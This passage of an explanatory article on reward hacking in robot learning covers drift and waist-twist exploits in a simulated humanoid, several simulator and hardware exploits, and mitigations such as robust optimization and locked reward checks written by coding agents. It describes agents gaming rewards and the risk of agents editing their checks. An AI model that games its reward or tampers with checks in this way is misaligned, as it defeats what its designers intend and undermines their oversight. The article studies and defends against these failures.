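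The top of the curve is flat, so very slow drift loses almost nothing. For small speeds the loss is about $v^2/\sigma^2$, or $4v^2$ here. At 0.05 m/s it is 1%, and at 0.01 m/s it is 0.04%. Now suppose that drifting has some other benefit, $g(v)$, perhaps because the robot balances more easily while stepping than while standing. The total is then

$$f(v) = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2} + g(v), \qquad f'(0) = 0 + g'(0)$$

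The bell curve is flat at zero speed, so if the benefit has any upward slope there, the total rises as the robot starts to move, and standing still is not the best policy. With a benefit of $0.5v$, for example, the best speed is about 0.06 m/s.

A narrower curve reduces the drift but does not eliminate it. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the same benefit, the speed that maximizes the reward falls to about 0.0025 m/s. But a robot drifting at 0.3 m/s would then earn only 0.0001, and slowing down slightly would barely change its reward, so it would have little to learn from.

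When the command is zero, Bora's repair subtracts a penalty $\lambda\lvert v\rvert$, which has a sharp corner at zero instead of a flat top. The slope for forward drift becomes $g'(0) - \lambda$, which is negative if $\lambda$ is larger than $g'(0)$, so standing still becomes at least a local optimum. With a weight of 1.5, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s. At a steady 0.04 m/s, a robot would still move 2.4 metres in a minute, which matters if someone is standing in front of it.

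#### Why the waist twisted

Bora left out the penalty for turning the waist when training on rough ground, because the settings came from a robot that turns at the hips. The robot's waist moved to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. This policy had a higher logged reward (27.4 against 25.7) and fewer falls (2.8% against 5.3%) than the one Bora later trained to correct the twist.

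When no term in the reward directly penalizes or rewards a joint's angle, the angle depends on its small side effects on the other terms. If a larger angle always helps slightly, the best angle is the largest one possible. Suppose each extra radian of waist twist adds 0.1 to the reward. Without a penalty, the waist twists to its limit of 45 degrees. With a penalty of $0.5q^2$ for an angle of $q$ radians, the best angle is $0.1/(2 \times 0.5) = 0.1$ radians, or about 6 degrees.

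In the final version, Bora gave the waist its own command, a target angle between about −40 and +40 degrees that was zero half the time, and rewarded the robot for matching it. This reward is also a Gaussian, which is nearly flat at its peak, so small errors again barely reduce it. The average waist error at the end of each training stage was 3 to 4 degrees, although the flat peak may not be the only cause.

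After the correction straightened its waist, the robot fell almost twice as often. The twist may have helped it balance. A designer who compared only reward and falls would have kept the twisted policy and discovered the fault when the robot had to look or reach straight ahead.

All these results come from one simulated robot and a single training seed, so the size of the drift and the benefit of the repair might differ on another robot. The argument about the flat top doesn't depend on these results, since a few lines of algebra are enough to check it.

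### Limits the simulator did not enforce

A reward can describe the right outcome and still fail if the robot can reach that outcome in a way the designer thought impossible. Batra and colleagues gave Dharna and colleagues a first-hand account of a simulated humanoid that moved without using its feet. A training episode for such a robot normally ends when its torso drops below a set height. Batra's group removed this rule to see what would happen when their program searched for as many different gaits as possible, sorted by the share of time each foot touched the ground.

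They had assumed a value near zero was unreachable, because a walking robot has to put its feet down. The humanoid immediately fell over, then pushed itself along with its hips while holding its torso and hands in the air. Restoring the height rule would prevent this. The rule's stated purposes were to save computing time and make learning more stable, but it had also constrained how the robot moved. As Dharna and colleagues point out, it hides solutions that work, and a robot that has fallen over in a collapsed building might need one of them.

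Faults in a simulator can also let agents earn reward in unintended ways. Baker and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo simulator, rewarding hiders for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. In an early version without boundaries, the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to force ramps out through the walls.

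A robot that learned to ride a box in a simulator might fail as soon as it left the simulator, because it could not do this on a real floor. The danger is greater when the simulator's fault is too small to see in a video, for example if the simulated feet grip slightly better than real ones.

In another simulated case, Dennis and colleagues (2020) trained a program to vary the resistance of a robot's joints during each episode, so that the robot would practise under different forces. Two policies controlled the robot in turn, and the program's reward was the difference between their scores. This reward was meant to favour conditions that one policy could handle and the other could not yet. But the program seems to have learned to distinguish the policies, make the task easy for one and push harder against the other. If the policies score 80 and 60, reducing the weaker one's score to 10 raises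 the program's reward from 20 to 70 without teaching the robot anything.

The researchers never fully worked out how the program recognised the policies, and training in this setting failed. Fixing the forces before each episode would be one way to ensure that both policies faced the same ones.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to leave the area where they had control, after which the game's built-in controller took over and won battles for them. The researchers stopped this by changing the boundary. A robot can also have a backup controller that takes over near a safety limit. If the backup controls the robot well and the reward continues while it is active, the policy may learn to approach the limit on purpose. Penalizing each takeover, as RoboBallet did for blocked commands, should discourage this.

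Physical hardware has properties that no simulator includes. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to build an electronic circuit that would oscillate 25,000 times per second. Their scoring also rewarded any output signal, even noise, and stability was tested for only two milliseconds. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers and generated no stable signal of its own. It would presumably have stopped working in another room, and a longer test would have exposed the problem sooner. Similarly, a robot policy trained on hardware in a single laboratory can come to depend on that laboratory's lighting or floor.

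### How often robots do this

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their collection shows that it occurs in many kinds of system, but not how often. They selected the accounts, including 16 newly written by the researchers involved, and nobody counted the training runs that went as intended.

The selection also favours behaviour that is funny and easy to see, such as a humanoid sliding along on its hips, over duller failures, such as an arm that always stops 2 cm short. Exploits that nobody notices are never reported. The twisted waist might have gone unnoticed, because it looked like an improvement in the logs. The true rate of exploits could therefore be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

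A better estimate would come from checking every project in a fixed set. The audit of driving rewards by Knox and colleagues came closer to this and reported loopholes in only one case, but it covered only published work. Researchers can also measure how often an algorithm exploits a particular fault by repeating training runs, but they usually introduce the fault themselves.

The robot cases in this section come from simulation, where training is cheap and a fall damages no hardware. Physical robots can also satisfy the reward without doing the task, as did the chain of actuators that learned to end its episodes by exceeding a current limit.

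### Whether stronger learners exploit more

According to Bora's summary, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more, and that the increase can be abrupt. One of their test environments was a traffic simulation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) later used a version in which the faulty reward is based on the vehicles' speed instead of their commuting time. An abrupt increase is a problem for testing, because a weaker agent may show no sign of the exploit that a stronger one will find.

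A 2024 case from the computer game NetHack fits this finding. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon, using extra rewards derived from a language model. Its recorded success rate was 40%, far higher than that of earlier methods, but it had stayed on the top level. It ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other creatures look like the Oracle, and the software counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that their agent explored more effectively, but they did not test this.

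Skill can also make an agent less likely to exploit a flawed reward. In a 2022 Minecraft experiment, a glitch let an agent display an item in its inventory without making it, and the reward counted the item anyway. An agent that started from a broad range of recorded human play exploited the glitch, while one that started from recordings of the first few minutes of play did not. The researchers attributed this to the second agent already knowing the basic steps well, so that it could go on to earn larger rewards for later items, which required real tools.

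Suppose the glitch is worth 1 and the full task is worth 10. An agent then earns more from the glitch only if it completes the task less than 10% of the time. Greater capability should therefore help when the task, done properly, earns more than the exploit. If the exploit earns more than the best possible performance of the task, a better learner will find the exploit more reliably. The twisted waist is probably an example of the second case, since the corrected robot had a lower logged reward. Exploits also don't require unusual computing power; Bora trained the humanoid on one laptop.

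### Measuring the outcome separately

The obvious precaution is to measure success with something the reward does not include. A plot of the waist joint's angle would have been enough to reveal that problem. But a separate measure can also miss a failure, as several examples from Bora's humanoid show.

A robot was trained to stand on one leg using a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder as the robot improves. The curriculum increased the target movement whenever the average error over ten joints was below 0.25 radians. The logged error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians, so the curriculum advanced seven times without a delay. But the lifting hip was missing its target by 59 degrees, and the robot kept both feet on the ground.

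The test missed the failure because it averaged the error across all ten joints and the whole movement. A hip that is off by 1.03 radians for 30% of the movement adds only $0.3 \times 1.03/10 = 0.03$ radians to the average. If the other nine joints were perfect, the hip would have to be off by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, to fail the test. A check for falls did not help either, because a robot with both feet down is very stable. Bora recommends testing the largest error of any joint that should move, and checking directly that the lifted foot carries less than 1 newton and reaches a minimum height.

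Random exploration can also distort a measurement. During training, the recorded height of the foot was 61% to 69% of its target, but with exploration switched off, the robot did not lift the foot. The random moves had been tipping the ankle so far that the foot rocked onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. A designer should therefore test the policy without exploration if the robot will run without it in use.

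A third error came from the stability test. Bora reset many simulated robots together, waited, and pushed them all at the same moment. A gentle push of 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2 m/s from the same side knocked over 50%. The robots were all at the same point in their stride, so the test measured their stability at one vulnerable moment instead of over the whole walk. Adding more robots would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error. With random timing and results averaged over four directions, the gentle push knocked over 3% of the walking robots and the strong push 47%.

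### Training against the worst plausible reward

Separate measures reveal an exploit after training. Liu and colleagues try to prevent exploits by assuming from the start that the reward is only partly right. Their method needs a *reference policy*, an existing behaviour that the designer trusts, such as a slow but reliable gait. It also needs an estimate of the correlation $r$ between the written reward, called the *proxy*, and the intended reward under the reference policy. This correlation ranges from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

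Many different intended rewards could have the same correlation with the proxy. The method looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. Liu and colleagues show that the true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

$$r\,\bar R - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar R^2}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the new policy's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy's reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies divide their time among situations and actions.

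Suppose a cautious policy has $\bar R = 2$ and $\chi^2 = 5$, and a bolder one has $\bar R = 3$ and $\chi^2 = 25$. Ordinary training prefers the bolder policy. The guaranteed improvements are:

| Correlation | Cautious policy | Bolder policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.35 | −2.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.69 | −0.76 |
| 0.97 | 1.70 | 1.94 |

At a correlation of 0.7, only the cautious policy is sure to improve on the reference policy. At 0.3, neither policy is sure to improve on it, and the designer would do better to keep the reference. The bolder policy has the better guarantee only when the proxy is almost perfect.

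Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control, a grid world and a language model. The method had better worst-case results than ORPO, an earlier method that penalises distance from a reference policy, and remained competitive on the true reward. Part of the advantage came from more thorough training of the network that estimates this distance, since ORPO also improved with the same training. None of the tests involved a robot arm or a walking robot.

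The correlation is hard to know because the designer couldn't write down the intended reward. The researchers tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. The guarantee also covers only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes. When a trained policy took other actions, the researchers left those runs out of the worst-case score and reported separately how often this happened.

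A variant assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This makes the worst case easier to interpret, because the designer can see which weights would do the most damage. The variant's advantage shrank when the intended reward included a feature the designer had not listed, as happened with the waist. The general version held up better in that test.

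### Checking experience before learning from it

Opryshko and colleagues take another approach, modification-considering value learning, which decides whether the robot should learn from each new experience. The software first trains a reward-predicting network on recordings that contain no exploits. Later, if the robot receives a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, the software makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It then runs both resulting policies and scores them with the reward predictions and value estimates the robot had before this training. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

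One test used a simulated four-legged robot with a fault that imitated a motion sensor overloading on impact. The robot received a false bonus when it moved forward fast and hit the ground hard. Suppose a normal step earns 1 and a stamping step earns 10 because of the fault. The copy that learns from the 10 starts to stamp and walks badly. Stamping earns no credit under the earlier predictions, so this copy scores lower and the software discards the experience.

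With ordinary training, the robot pursued the false bonus and failed to learn to move well. With the check, its performance over ten training runs was close to that of a robot trained on the correct reward. The check also worked for a simulated arm with a hidden button worth 50 points and for a two-legged runner with a faulty speed sensor. Training with the check took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

Discarding surprising rewards worked less well in a grid-world test because some surprises are real improvements. Replacing them with large penalties was also less effective. Another shortcut, which keeps the reward predictions fixed after the first recordings and drops the check, matched training on the correct reward in five of seven tasks but failed badly where the predictions were wrong. In one run with the four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while real performance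 collapsed.

The method can reject a false bonus only if the robot's earlier estimates do not already assign value to the behaviour. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to hit targets instead of finishing the race. If the first recordings include reward for hitting targets, the check will accept more of that reward. It would probably have missed the twisted waist too, because the reward there was unsurprising.

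The check also requires predicting what each copy would do. In the robot tests, the software did this by running both copies in the simulator. Without an accurate model of its own movements, a real robot would have to carry out the suspicious behaviour to evaluate it.

Opryshko and colleagues compared their method with penalizing distance from a safe policy. Suppose the safe policy earns a reward of 10, the intended one 20 and the exploit 50, and their distances from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 5. The penalty per unit of distance must be below 5 for the intended policy to beat the safe one, but above 10 for it to beat the exploit, so no single penalty does both. In one of their four grid worlds, no penalty worked in any run. In another, some penalty worked in every run for one way of turning the learned values into a policy. They tested a penalty like ORPO's, not the newer version by Liu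 and colleagues.

### Rewards written by coding agents

Programs built on language models can now also write the reward. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) used such coding agents to run experiments on eight physical stations, each with two robot arms. The tasks included inserting pins into holes and fitting a graphics card into a computer.

For each task, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the check should be. A coding agent then wrote a program that uses sensor data to determine whether the robot has succeeded. For a zip tie, the program checks whether the strap passes through the head in two camera views. With only one view, a strap lying in front of the head might have counted as fastened, just as the gripper in front of the object had looked like a grasp. For the pins, the program combines the camera image with the gripper's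 height and the force on it, so a failure would count as a success only if several sensors gave misleading readings at once.

Xiao and colleagues also separated writing the reward from improving the policy. They tested the zip-tie check on recordings that the agent could not train on, using a scoring method it could not change. They then locked the finished check, so the agents that trained the policies could read its results but could not edit it to make their robots look better.

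The reported success rates reached 99%, but the robot had eight tries at each task. If the tries were independent, a 44% success rate on each would be enough to reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure because recovering from a mistake is a useful skill, and a robot that adjusts after each failure does more than repeat the same attempt.

Errors in the check also matter more when the robot can try repeatedly. If the check wrongly accepts 2% of failures and runs after every try, a robot that fails eight times in a row has a 15% chance of being recorded as successful. The held-out recordings help estimate that 2%, but only for the kinds of failure that people thought to record. Training then favours whatever movements the check accepts, including failures that nobody recorded. Locking the check stops the agents from tampering with it but preserves any mistakes in it. A person therefore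 still needs to watch a sample of the accepted runs and unlock the check to fix it when one is wrong.
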